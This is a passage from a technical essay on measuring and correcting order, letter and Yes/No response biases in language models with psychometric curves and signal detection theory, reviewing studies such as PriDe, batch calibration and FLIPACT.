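Half the sum of the test jar's log-odds in the two orders is the evidence, and half their difference is the bias. Suppose the test jar holds 110 beans, and its log-odds are 0.6 as option A and 1.4 as option B. The evidence is then 1.0 and the bias −0.4. Repeating the calculation at the other stimulus strengths shows where the evidence crosses zero. If it crosses at equal jars, the whole PSE of +4 beans came from the format. If it crosses elsewhere, the model is treating the numbers themselves unequally, for instance by favouring the round number 100.

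This swap changes the test jar's letter and its place together, so it gives only the sum of p and ℓ. Separating them requires two more prompts that list B first.

| Order of letters in the prompt | Test jar | Log-odds of the test jar | Example at x = +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | first, letter A | E + p + ℓ | 0.6 |
| B, A | first, letter B | E + p − ℓ | 2.0 |
| B, A | second, letter A | E − p + ℓ | 0.0 |
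| A, B | second, letter B | E − p − ℓ | 1.4 |

The evidence is the mean of all four values, 1.0. The position bias is half the difference between the mean of the first two rows (1.3) and the mean of the last two (0.7), which is 0.3. The label bias is half the difference between the mean for letter A (0.3) and the mean for letter B (1.7), which is −0.7. The model is therefore biased toward the letter B by 0.7 nats and toward the first place by 0.3, and in an ordinary A/B list the two biases partly cancel. If the researcher replaced the letters with neutral bullet points and the position bias stayed the same, the overall bias would change direction, and the PSE with the test jar first would be −3 beans instead of +4.

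The four prompts also allow a check of the additive model. If it holds, the mean for the two prompts with letters in alphabetical order should equal the mean for the two with letters out of order, and here both are 1.0. A difference would mean that listing the letters out of order has an effect the additive model omits.

The four-prompt design works for letters because they have no meaning of their own. In Laubrock's authorship task, averaging over both orders of "KI" and "Mensch" cancels the position bias. This bias was large for the OLMo 2 base model, which answered "KI" for 89% of the chat messages with one order and for none with the other. But a preference for the word "KI" remains in the average, since the word means AI in both prompts. Qwen 2.5 7B's bias against the answer "below" in the circle-size task could be such a preference. To detect a word preference, the researcher has to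 reverse the question, as Dong and colleagues did for the words Yes and No.

### Letters or places

Researchers disagree about whether the answer letters or the positions of the options cause most of the bias in multiple-choice tests. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of cultural values in language models, summarises an influential 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, which attributed the bias mainly to the letters. When Zheng and colleagues moved the letters to other positions, the models' choices remained about as uneven. When they removed the letters and scored the text of the options instead, an index of unevenness fell from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5 on MMLU and from 28.7 to 13.7 for Falcon-7B-Instruct.

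In Falcon, almost half of the unevenness remained without letters, so the letters cannot be the only cause. Removing them also changes the scoring method, since the answers then have several tokens and different lengths. According to Didenko and colleagues, this lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on CSQA, a test of common sense.

The preferred letter differed between models. On 1,000 questions with evenly distributed correct answers, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%, while GPT-3.5-Turbo chose C most often (32.3%). These shares show the direction of a preference but are a poor measure of its size in nats. In a two-choice version of the jar task with σ = 3 nats, a bias of 0.5 nats toward A, and A correct on half of the items, greedy choice gives A 55% of the time when the jars differ by 20 beans and 51% when they differ by 60. The same bias therefore produces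 a more uneven distribution when the questions are harder for the model.

In later work, Didenko and colleagues conclude that the size of the bias is well established but its direction is in dispute. They cite a study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues in which 43 models tended to choose A even after the researchers randomised the order of the options, and another by Rupprecht and colleagues that found a preference for options late in the list.

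Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, gave MMLU questions to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, with or without answer letters and with the options in fixed or random order. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's choices and an even split, where zero means they match, was 0.0191 in the standard format, 0.0101 without letters and 0.0033 with letters and random option order. Order appears to matter more than letters here, which would contradict Zheng and colleagues.

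However, shuffling the options cannot remove a preference for the first position or for the letter A, because every question still has both. If the shares were calculated by position, the fall in divergence to 0.0033 must have another cause, such as the positions of the correct answers in the original order. The divergence was smallest (0.0018) when the options were shuffled and had no letters, but accuracy fell from 67.6% to 23.8%, about chance with four options. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the source of the bias.

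In Foster's matching-pennies game, described earlier, Gemma 4 31B always chose the action listed first, whatever its letter, which is clearer evidence that position has an effect. With current models, it seems safest to measure p and ℓ separately for each model and prompt.

### Whether reordering leaves sensitivity unchanged

In signal detection theory, a preference that adds the same amount to the log-odds for every item shifts the criterion. In an example with test jars of 80 and 120 beans, σ is 3 nats and the bias is −0.4 nats in one order and +0.4 in the other. The mean log-odds for the two jars are 4 nats apart in both orders, so d′ is 4/3 ≈ 1.33 in both, while the criterion c changes from +0.13 to −0.13. If the additive model is right, reordering the options should change c but not d′.

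Laubrock checked this in six model families. When the two answer options were swapped, the mean absolute change was 0.78 in c and 0.16 in d′. The changes in d′ had no consistent direction. Adding a sentence about the share of AI texts had smaller effects, 0.42 on c and 0.13 on d′.

Changing the stated base rate from 20% to 80% should also move only the criterion. He reports a more detailed test for this change, with 72 comparisons, one for each combination of model, text collection and option order.

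| Result of raising the stated share of AI texts | All 72 comparisons | 14 comparisons with varied answers |
|---|---|---|
| c shifted reliably | 42 | 14 |
| d′ changed reliably | 28 | 3 |
| Average size of the change in d′ | 0.14 | 0.10 |

In 24 of the 72 comparisons, c could not change because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both base rates. Laubrock's d′ comes from the graded log-odds, so it can still change in those comparisons. The last column covers the 14 comparisons in which the answers varied enough at both base rates.

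The criterion reading is a good approximation for these 14 comparisons but is less accurate over the whole set. Laubrock found a change in d′ in 28 of 72 comparisons, whereas 95% confidence intervals would wrongly indicate a change in about 4 if d′ never changed. Swapping the options changed d′ by about half as much as post-training did on average (0.34), so comparing two models with different option orders could confound the two effects. Laubrock therefore averaged d′ over both orders and compared models only on identical prompts. He also describes the criterion as a property of the model together with the prompt.

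How the researcher calculates d′ also affects this test, because z(H) − z(FA) depends on the criterion when the two kinds of item differ in spread. Let r be the slope of the straight line obtained by plotting z(H) against z(FA) for different criteria, which is 1 when the spreads are equal. Then

change in z(H) − z(FA) = −2 · (r − 1)/(r + 1) · change in c.

Dong and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to imitate a copy of itself whose internal states they had shifted toward answering Yes, then tested it on QuestBench, which asks whether a problem contains enough information to solve it. The criterion c fell by 1.99 and d′ rose by 0.72. Because r was 1.42 for this model, the formula predicts a rise of 0.69 from the criterion shift alone, so the higher d′ is little evidence of greater sensitivity. The AUC changed by only −0.012. On another test, with an r of 0.80, the formula predicts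 a change in d′ of −0.13, and the measured change was −0.14. The formula is less accurate on ACPBench, a planning test with only 170 questions, where it predicts −0.08 but d′ rose by 0.16.

Across all four models that Dong and colleagues trained this way, and on every benchmark they could score, c moved toward acting. The AUC stayed within 0.02 of its original value on the five benchmarks where they could calculate it. These results are better evidence for a pure criterion shift than any available for option order. A test of reordering should also use the AUC of the log-odds.

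### When order interacts with content

The additive model fails if the effect of order depends on what the options contain. Suppose the log-odds of the test jar are 0.12x − 0.4 when the prompt lists it first and 0.08x + 0.4 when it lists it second. The language model is then more sensitive to the difference in bean counts when the test jar comes first. With σ = 3 nats, d′ for the jars with 80 and 120 beans is 1.60 when the test jar comes first and 1.07 when it comes second. The PSEs are +3.3 and −5 beans respectively, so they are no longer equally far from zero.

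Half the difference between the two orders is now 0.02x − 0.4, which ranges from −0.8 nats at x = −20 to zero at x = +20. No single number describes this bias, which would look strong in an experiment that used only smaller test jars and almost absent in one that used only larger ones. The average of the two orders still has a slope of 0.1, but neither prompt has that slope. Order has changed how much the evidence affects the answer, which a shift in the criterion cannot do.

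A constant d′ does not rule out every interaction. For example, a model might use position only when the jars are close to equal. Suppose its preference for the first option is 1 nat when the jars are equal and falls linearly to zero when they differ by 20 beans. For jars of 80 and 120 beans, order has no effect on d′ or c, but with a slope of 0.1, the PSE is −6.7 beans in one order and +6.7 in the other. A researcher who tested only those two jars would conclude that the model has no position bias.

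Half the difference between the orders is therefore worth plotting against stimulus strength. The plot is a horizontal line if the additive model holds, and it requires only two forward passes per item.

The effect should also be the same size for individual items of the same strength. Rounding errors explain differences of about 0.1 nats, but much larger differences mean the effect depends on the item's wording or content. If these differences are unrelated to the correct answer, they act as extra noise. With σ = 3 nats, a standard deviation of 1 nat in the effect across items lowers d′ by about 5%, and a standard deviation of 3 nats lowers it by about 29%.

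Models can differ greatly in how much the shift varies from text to text. In Laubrock's base-rate test, the shift in log-odds had a standard deviation between texts of only 0.08 to 0.33 nats in the base models, but up to 3.14 nats in the post-trained ones. An additive shift therefore describes the base models reasonably well, but some of the post-trained models evidently combined the base rate with the text in a more complicated way. The same could be true of option order, so a test on a base model does not establish how its post-trained version behaves.

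### Tool questions with a calculated evidence score

Bias is harder to measure when nobody knows how much evidence an item contains, so Dong and colleagues built FLIPACT, a set of 1,880 tool questions, around a calculated score. They tested 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

A rule calculates the evidence for Yes. Each situation has a state v, a whole number that is zero when everything is normal, and each tool changes the state by an amount δμ, where δ is the direction and μ the strength from 1 to 3. The score is the amount by which the tool brings the state closer to normal:

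ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

A very dry room has v = −2. A humidifier adds 2, which brings the room to 0, so its score ΔU is +2. An industrial dehumidifier subtracts 3, which brings the room to −5, so its score is −3. The correct answer is Yes only if ΔU is above zero. For a person who is slightly too hot (+1), an ice bath (−2) overshoots to −1, so the score is 0 and the answer is No.

Dong and colleagues then fitted

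P(Yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ)),

where σ( ) is the logistic function and τ is the crossing point, which includes any bias. A positive τ means that the model says Yes less often than the rule warrants, which they call conservative. Of the 21 models with a well-measured τ, 18 were conservative. Errors in the tool descriptions are unlikely to explain this, because simulated errors moved τ the other way.

P(Yes) in this study comes from sampled answers, not token probabilities. Dong and colleagues sampled one short answer per question at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8, except for Gemma 4 31B, which used greedy choice. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to the chosen share and discards the rest. If Yes and No are the only candidates, the less likely answer is discarded once the other reaches 80%, which at this temperature happens at log-odds of 0.97 nats.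 Most answers were therefore close to greedy choices. When Dong and colleagues reran nine models with a different random seed, 93% to 100% of the answers stayed the same.

The slope a is therefore comparable to that of a greedy curve across items, not to a slope in nats for a single item.

The Yes-rates hardly depended on the size of the evidence. For the median model, they were between 0.13 and 0.17 at scores from −3 to −1, and between 0.40 and 0.52 at scores from 0 to +3. The rate jumped between −1 and 0, one unit below the rule's boundary. But all the questions with a score of 0 were slight overshoots like the ice bath, and Dong and colleagues note that they cannot tell from their data whether the models or the rule put the boundary in an odd place.

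These flat stretches affect the meaning of τ. A model that said Yes to 47% of helpful actions and 15% of harmful ones, the median rates in this study, would have a d′ of 0.96 and a c of 0.56. The relation Dong and colleagues found between τ and c/d′ would give it a τ of about +1.8. But +1.8 lies on a flat stretch, where the Yes-rate is about the same at +1 as at +3. The positive τ reflects a general reluctance to say Yes, which c describes directly. If the models had compared a graded amount of evidence with a strict threshold, the jump would have moved to a higher score.

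### A preference for the word No

A reluctance to say Yes can come from a strict standard for using tools or from a preference for the word No. Reversing the question can separate these causes. In the jar task, a researcher could ask "Does the test jar hold more beans?" and "Does the test jar hold fewer beans?" Let E be the evidence that it holds more and w the preference for the word Yes. The log-odds of Yes are then E + w for the first question and −E + w for the second. If these are −0.5 and −2.5, half their difference gives E = 1.0 and half their sum gives w = −1.5. The greedy answer to both questions is No, even though the positive E favors the test jar holding more.

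Dong and colleagues applied this method to 16 models. In place of asking whether the tool was a wise choice, they asked whether using it would be unwise, whether the person should avoid it, or whether it was a mistake. They converted the answers so that a No to these questions counted as a vote for using the tool, and then fitted the same curve. A preference for No, measured as b in units of the evidence score, makes the model look too cautious with the original question and too ready to act with the reversed ones:

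τ(original) = τ_d + b and τ(reversed) = τ_d − b

Here τ_d is the threshold that remains once the preference for a word has cancelled out.

| Model | τ, original question | τ, reversed questions | Threshold τ_d | Preference for No, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | +3.07 | −3.41 | −0.17 | +3.24 |
| GLM-4 32B | +2.56 | −4.28 | −0.86 | +3.42 |
| phi-4 | +1.45 | +2.93 | +2.19 | −0.74 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +2.50 | +3.10 | +2.80 | −0.30 |

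(The values for the reversed questions follow from τ_d and b. Those beyond ±3 are outside the range of the scores, so only their sign is reliable.)

Qwen3.5 27B appears to be the most conservative model in the table on the original question, answering Yes only 18% of the time. But it also tended to answer No when asked whether using the tool was a mistake, and it no longer appears conservative once this bias toward No is removed. Two smaller Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4 32B showed the same pattern. The other 12 models remained conservative. Of these, phi-4 and three Gemma models answered Yes to 75% to 90% of the questions about whether using a tool was unwise or a mistake, which is consistent with a real bias against approving tool use.

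As in the formula at the start of this section, b is in score units, so the same preference gives a larger b when the slope is smaller. The values of b range from 3.0 to 4.0 across the three Qwen3.5 models, but multiplying each by the model's slope from the main run gives a preference of about 2 on the log-odds scale of the Yes-rate in all three.

One objection is that "wise" and "a mistake" are not exact opposites. Someone might think that a rivet gun is neither a wise choice for a loose joint nor a mistake, and answer No to both questions without preferring the word "No". Two results make this less likely to be the full explanation. The four models changed sign with all three reversed wordings, including "unwise", which is closer to an exact opposite of "wise". Dong and colleagues also tested JEV, a model that returns the probability that a statement is true and writes no text, so it cannot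 be biased toward an answer word. Its b was −0.20 ± 0.24, close to the expected zero, and its τ was still +1.35. But JEV is a single closed model, and it received the questions in a different form.

Dong and colleagues compared the models' slopes under reworded questions and different answer formats with those from the original question. The ranking of the models stayed much the same for five rewordings, for "Answer No or Yes", and for lettered options with Yes first, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.94. With lettered options and No first, the correlation fell to 0.58. If order only shifted the criterion, the ranking should have held in that format too. The comparison covers only 16 models and one run, but it suggests that some formats change how well a model separates good from bad uses of a tool.

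### Yes and No across many models

Other surveys also find that preferences for Yes or No are common, but they differ on the direction. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 questions about words such as "probably" and "might". One example states that Savir is probably going to be at the party and asks whether he might be there. Most models preferred one answer regardless of the logic, with some leaning strongly toward Yes and others toward No.

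Hasan and colleagues summarise each model by its competence floor, the lower of its accuracies on questions where Yes is correct and questions where No is correct. A model that always says Yes gets zero. Only 9 of the 29 models did better than random guessing by this measure. That does not mean that the other 20 could not tell valid from invalid conclusions. With equal spreads, the floor is

Φ(d′/2 − |c|),

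which is below one half whenever |c| is larger than d′/2. A model with a d′ of 1 and a c of 1 would be right on 93% of the questions where the answer is No and on 31% of those where it is Yes. Its floor of 0.31 is worse than guessing, but its AUC would be 0.76. The low floors are good evidence of bias, and one would need the log-odds or d′ to judge how much of the logic the models missed.

Hasan and colleagues also describe two earlier studies that borrowed methods from questionnaire research. People answering questionnaires tend to agree with whatever the question proposes, which psychologists call acquiescence. Braun (2025) tested models for this with 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts, such as "do you agree" and "don't you agree", and found that the models leaned toward No in English. Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) compared 2,578 pairs of questions in nine models and found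 that the models generally did not show the response biases that people do. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a model will lean toward Yes because people do.

Reversing the question is not always neutral. Hasan and colleagues asked some questions with a negative adjective ("Is it incorrect that") and others with "not" ("Is it not correct that"). Accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between questions with the same meaning. They point out that "Is it not correct that" can sound like an invitation to agree, so a Yes may mean the opposite of what the researcher intended. It makes sense to fit the original and reversed wordings separately and compare their slopes before calculating b. If the reversed curve is much flatter, or slopes the wrong way, the model may have misread the question, and half the difference between the PSEs no longer measures a preference for a word.

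## Removing order and label bias, and the effect on the curve

Most methods for removing a preference for an answer letter, word or position subtract a constant k from the answer log-odds, which leaves the slope a unchanged and moves the PSE by k/a. The methods differ mainly in how they choose k. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) describes several of them as rules that give the answer "positive" when the log-odds exceed a reference point. In one variant, the reference point is the log-odds for the same question without worked examples. That value can vary with the stimulus, so subtracting it can also change the slope.

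Researchers call several of these methods "calibration" and compare them to zeroing a weighing scale. The methods aim to remove bias, not to match confidence to accuracy. Unlike temperature scaling, they don't change the curve's slope, so an overconfident model stays overconfident.

### Prompts without content

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a few worked examples followed by a text to classify as positive or negative. The model favoured answers that were frequent among the examples or appeared last in them. Reordering four examples could change the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter version from 54% to 93%. With one prompt, the best threshold for calling a text positive was a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.5, a shift of 0.75 nats in log-odds.

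Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures the shift by replacing the text with something meaningless, such as "N/A". With one pair of examples, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% for "N/A", or log-odds of 0.48. Zhao and colleagues divide each answer's probability by its probability for the meaningless input and choose the answer with the larger result. This is equivalent to subtracting 0.48 from the log-odds of every text.

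In the jar task, "N/A" could replace both numbers. If the log-odds of A are then −0.4, subtracting them from 0.1x − 0.4 leaves 0.1x and moves the PSE from +4 beans to zero. If the missing numbers themselves shift the log-odds to −1.0, the corrected PSE is −6, and the shape of the curve would not reveal the error.

*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports such an error from applying the method to QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" as both the question and the sentence, the model favoured "entailment", perhaps because the two texts were identical. The correction lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, from 81.2% to 56.9%. The jar prompt also compares two things, so it makes sense to try several meaningless inputs and check that they give similar log-odds.

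The published formula needs a small change before it can produce a curve. Zhao and colleagues apply a softmax to the divided probabilities, which is harmless in their study because they use only the top answer. In the jar task, the softmax would limit the curve to values between 0.16 and 0.92 and create false lapses at both ends. Dividing each of the two divided probabilities by their sum, instead of applying the softmax, gives the correct probabilities.

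### Subtracting the mean over items

Zhou and colleagues' own method, batch calibration, needs no special prompt. It subtracts each answer's mean log-probability over a batch of unlabelled items. With a straight line and a mean stimulus strength of x̄ in the batch, the corrected log-odds are

a(x − PSE) − a(x̄ − PSE) = a(x − x̄).

The original PSE has dropped out. Whatever it was, the new one is the average stimulus that the researcher chose.

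With jars of 80 to 120 beans and a reference of 100, the average difference from the reference is zero, so batch calibration gives the right result if the whole shift comes from the prompt format. If the model really does treat 104 beans as equal to 100, the stimuli aren't balanced around its true boundary, and batch calibration removes a real effect. With jars of 100 to 140 beans, batch calibration moves the PSE to +20 beans.

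Subtracting the mean at partial strength γ moves the PSE to the weighted average (1 − γ) · PSE + γ · x̄. Using mean probabilities instead of mean log-probabilities also changes the result, leaving a PSE of +1.3 beans instead of zero in the original five-item table.

This weakness matters less when the aim is accuracy on a balanced test. With one worked example per class, batch calibration raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy on 13 tasks from 66.2% to 74.4%. But without examples, it lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 67.9% on CB, a small test of textual entailment, and from 69.1% to 65.0% on MRPC, a paraphrase test. An uneven mix of correct answers could explain these losses, though Zhou and colleagues did not test this. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar correction at a strength of 0.75 and states that the correction lowers accuracy when the mix of labels is extreme.

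### Estimating the preference by reordering

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents PriDe, a method that avoids this problem by comparing each item with itself. PriDe averages the log-probability of each letter over reorderings in which every option appears once under every letter. For two options, the result equals half the difference between the two orders in the previous section, which was −0.4 nats with 110 beans in the test jar. PriDe does not separate the preference for a letter from the preference for a position.

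The researcher runs a small share of the items, typically 5%, in every order, averages the resulting letter probabilities (the "prior"), and uses this prior to correct the other items, each run in a single order. For two options, this takes about 5% more forward passes than no correction, whereas running every item in both orders takes twice as many.

The saving depends on the preference being similar across items. Zheng and colleagues found that a prior from one subject area worked reasonably well in others, but accuracy sometimes dropped slightly when the areas were very different.

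The table compares the methods in the jar task. The slope is 0.1 nats per bean throughout.

| Source of the shift | Beans in the test jar | PSE, uncorrected | PSE, PriDe or log-odds averaged over both orders | PSE, batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt format | 80 to 120 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| How the model compares the numbers | 80 to 120 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Prompt format | 100 to 140 | +4 | 0 | +20 |

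### Averaging log-odds or probabilities

Averaging an item's log-odds over both orders (ax + b and ax − b) cancels a constant order bias b, but averaging the probabilities does not. Their mean is

½ [1 / (1 + exp(−ax − b)) + 1 / (1 + exp(−ax + b))],

and on the log-odds scale its slope at the PSE is

4p(1 − p) · a, with p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b)).

A bias of 0.4 nats reduces the slope from 0.100 to 0.096, which hardly matters. With a bias of 3 nats, as in the earlier example of a model that favours the first jar, the slope at the PSE falls to 0.018. The curve then reaches 75% at 30 extra beans, compared with 11 if the researcher averages log-odds.

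With two options, both kinds of average always favour the same answer, so a study that reports only accuracy would not show the difference. Zheng and colleagues noticed that averaging probabilities over reorderings "remarkably flattens" the distribution. They suggest that averaging acts like a mixture of experts and leads to more deliberate predictions. A simpler explanation, from the formula, is that two confident answers that contradict each other average to about one half. Pooling sampled answers from both orders also flattens the curve for this reason.

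Multiplying the two probabilities, by contrast, makes the curve twice as steep as it should be. The product for the test jar, divided by the sum of the products for both jars, has log-odds of 2ax instead of ax. Taking the square root of each product before dividing restores the slope.

SCOPE, a method from Jeong and colleagues, instead estimates a model's preferred positions from meaningless prompts and then puts the correct option more often in the positions the model avoids. This makes lucky guesses less likely, but it would distort a psychometric curve because position would depend on the correct answer. Suppose a model prefers the first option by 1 nat. In the extreme case where the fuller jar always comes second, the log-odds are zero at both −10 and +10 beans, as if the model could not tell which jar was fuller.

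### How often answers change and where they go

Many studies judge these corrections by how unevenly a model chooses among the answer letters. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) shows that this measure combines two separate quantities. The experiments covered 41 versions of open-weight models on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options. Each model answered every question once per rotation of its options, so that each option appeared once under each letter. The model's answer was the letter with the highest probability.

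Suppose a model answers ten four-option questions, each in all four rotations, for a total of 40 answers. On six questions, it chooses the same option in every rotation. That option appears once under each letter, so these questions add six answers to each letter. On the other four questions, the chosen option changes with the rotation. The model always answers A on two of them and uses each letter once on the other two, which adds ten answers for A and two for each other letter. In total, the model answers A 16 times and each other letter 8 times.

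The flip rate F is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes, here 0.4. Let g be the shares of the letters among the answers to these questions (0.625, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125), and f their shares among all answers (0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2). The stable questions always contribute equal shares of ¼, so

f = (1 − F) · ¼ + F · g, and therefore f − ¼ = F · (g − ¼).

Taking the standard deviation across letters gives

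SD(f) = F · SD(g).

Ok and colleagues call SD(g) the positional skew. In the example it is 0.217, and multiplying it by the flip rate of 0.4 gives the pooled spread of 0.087. A second model could flip on only two questions and answer A every time on both. Its totals would also be 16, 8, 8 and 8, but its flip rate would be 0.2 and its skew 0.433. The identity holds for any set of orders in which every option appears equally often in every position, but it is only arithmetic and does not explain why answers change.

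Across all combinations of model and benchmark, the flip rate had a rank correlation of −0.95 with accuracy, compared with −0.33 for the skew. Part of the flip rate's correlation is unavoidable, because a question that flips produces at least one wrong answer, so with K options the flip rate cannot exceed K times the error rate. On the two-option benchmarks, the correlation was −0.74, no stronger than this limit alone would produce. On four-option benchmarks where accuracy was too low for the limit to matter, the correlation was still −0.88.

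Flips were concentrated on questions where the two most probable letters were close in probability. The margin between them separated flipping questions from stable ones with a median AUC of 0.85. The AUC was still 0.76 among questions that a model got wrong in every order, so the margin does more than separate easy questions from hard ones.

Ok and colleagues then compared corrections on the benchmarks with at least three options. The reversal method shows each question again with the options in reverse order and multiplies each option's two probabilities.

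| Correction | Flip rate | Skew | Effect of the correct letter on accuracy (points) | Accuracy (points) | Questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 | – | – |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Batch calibration | −3% | −39% | 8.2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Reversal | −42% | −24% | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal | −42% | −37% | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

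(The fourth column is the gap in accuracy between the best and worst letter for the correct answer. The percentages are geometric averages, and the last two columns are changes.)

PriDe and the reversal method narrow the accuracy gap by similar amounts, but PriDe mainly changes which letters the unstable answers fall on, while the reversal method mainly makes answers more stable. PriDe left the overall flip rate unchanged, although 3.5% of questions stopped flipping and 2.7% started. The reversal method also reduced the share of model pairs whose ranking depended on the order of the options from 15.4% to 10.6%, while PriDe left that share unchanged.

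About two in five of the answers that the reversal method stabilised were wrong. In nine out of ten of these cases, the model had already chosen the same wrong option more often than any other across the different orders, so the method mostly made existing errors consistent.

With four options, reversal removes only some letter preferences. It combines A with D and B with C, so a steady decline in preference from A to D cancels, but a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones remains. With two options, a constant preference cancels completely.

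Ok and colleagues tested three closed models to compare the effect of reordering with that of asking the same question again. GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.6% of its answers after reordering and 1.7% after a repeat. The figures for GPT-5.6 Terra were 6.7% and 6.2%. Only GPT-6 Luna clearly changed its answers more often after reordering (21.0%, against 16.8% after a repeat). Most answer changes in a closed model may therefore be ordinary variation between calls, although this test used only 535 questions from five MMLU subjects.

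### Flips, bias and sensitivity

For two options, it is only partly right to read the skew as bias and the flip rate as lack of sensitivity. That reading is also an interpretation, because Ok and colleagues do not calculate d′ or c. If every item has the same order bias, the greedy choice changes with the order only where the evidence is weaker than the bias, so the flip rate rises with the bias and falls as the evidence gets stronger. All the flips go to the same letter, so the skew is at its maximum of 0.5 however small the bias is.

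The skew is better understood as a measure of whether the flips go in the same direction, as they would if reordering only shifted the criterion. Flips in mixed directions suggest that the order effect varies between items.

PriDe's results suggest that much of the order effect varies in this way. If a constant preference caused all the flips, subtracting it would stop them, but the flip rate hardly changed. Errors in the estimated prior could also explain some of the remaining flips, and Ok and colleagues do not separate the two explanations.

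For a psychometric experiment with two answers, this is a good reason to run every item in both orders and average the log-odds. Averaging cancels each item's own order effect, whereas PriDe subtracts the same constant from every item. In the previous section's example, an order effect with a standard deviation of 3 nats across items lowered d′ by 29%. Averaging would undo that loss, but PriDe would not. Neither method corrects items on which the model misjudges the jars in both orders.

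### When to keep the bias

If we want to know how a model behaves with one fixed prompt, the model's criterion is part of the result. Suppose a shop's software always lists the new jar first and acts on the model's answer. The relevant PSE is then +4 beans, because a corrected PSE of zero would describe a prompt that the software never uses.

Some methods also remove preferences that the prompt was meant to create. In Laubrock's base-rate test, a statement that 80% of the texts came from an AI should raise the log-odds of "AI" for every text. A meaningless input after the same statement would probably show a similar rise, which contextual calibration would subtract. Batch calibration would also remove the effect. Averaging over both orders keeps it, because the base rate favours an answer for its meaning, not its position. Zhao and colleagues treat a preference for the more frequent answer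 in the worked examples as a bias because their sentiment test was balanced, but in another setting the examples might reflect how common each answer is.

A study can report the uncorrected PSE for each order alongside the corrected PSE. If the two orders give PSEs of +4 and −4 beans at a slope of 0.1, readers can see both the average of zero and the order bias of 0.4 nats, and use whichever suits their question.

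## When the answer token and the written answer disagree

Most of the curves so far come from the probabilities of A and B at one position, usually the first token of the reply. A model that writes freely may instead open with a phrase such as "The jar with more beans is", refuse, or work through the problem before it names a jar. The first-token probabilities then describe a reply the model would rarely give.

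The second item in the earlier answer-mass table illustrates this. The model gave the two letters only 0.05 of its probability, and A had 65% of that. Suppose the other 0.95 consists of 0.80 for an introductory phrase, which leads to A nine times out of ten, and 0.15 for a refusal. The probability that the model ends up writing A is a sum over the ways it can begin:

P(A written) = Σ P(opening) × P(A | opening)

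| Opening | Probability | Ends in A | Ends in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter | 0.05 | 0.0325 | 0.0175 |
| An introductory phrase | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| A refusal | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0.7525 | 0.0975 |

The log-odds of A are 0.62 from the first token and 2.04 from the written answers. At a slope of 0.1 nats per bean, the difference corresponds to 14 beans.

A reply can also start with a letter that isn't meant as an answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article. Suppose a model gives probability 0.10 to A as a label, 0.02 to A as an article and 0.12 to B. Counting the article raises the log-odds of A relative to B from −0.18 to 0, a shift of about 2 beans. The word-end correction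 does not help, because the word ends after "A" in both uses. Labels such as M and V avoid the problem.

### Mismatch rates

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often such mismatches occurred in six post-trained models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, using MMLU and 414 survey questions about public issues. They compared the option with the highest first-token probability to the option given in the model's greedy written reply, which they identified with a classifier trained for the task. They showed each question with its options in ten different orders. For the survey questions, they also used four versions of the instruction, including one that told the model to start with a single letter.

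On the survey questions, the mismatch rate fell with size in the Llama 2 models, from 66.2% at 7 billion parameters to 13.3% at 70 billion. Refusals caused part of the mismatch, but much of it remained without them. Stricter instructions lowered the rate in five of the six models, but adding a sample answer, "Answer: C", often raised it. With this sample, the first-token answer from Llama 2 70B was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the instruction to start with a letter. The model's written answers with the sample were spread more evenly.

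| Model (MMLU) | Mismatch rate | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |

Similar accuracy can hide this disagreement. In Mistral 7B v0.1, the two methods differ by less than one point in accuracy but disagree on about one question in seven. Psychometric curves fitted with each method could likewise have similar slopes even if the methods gave different answers to many items.

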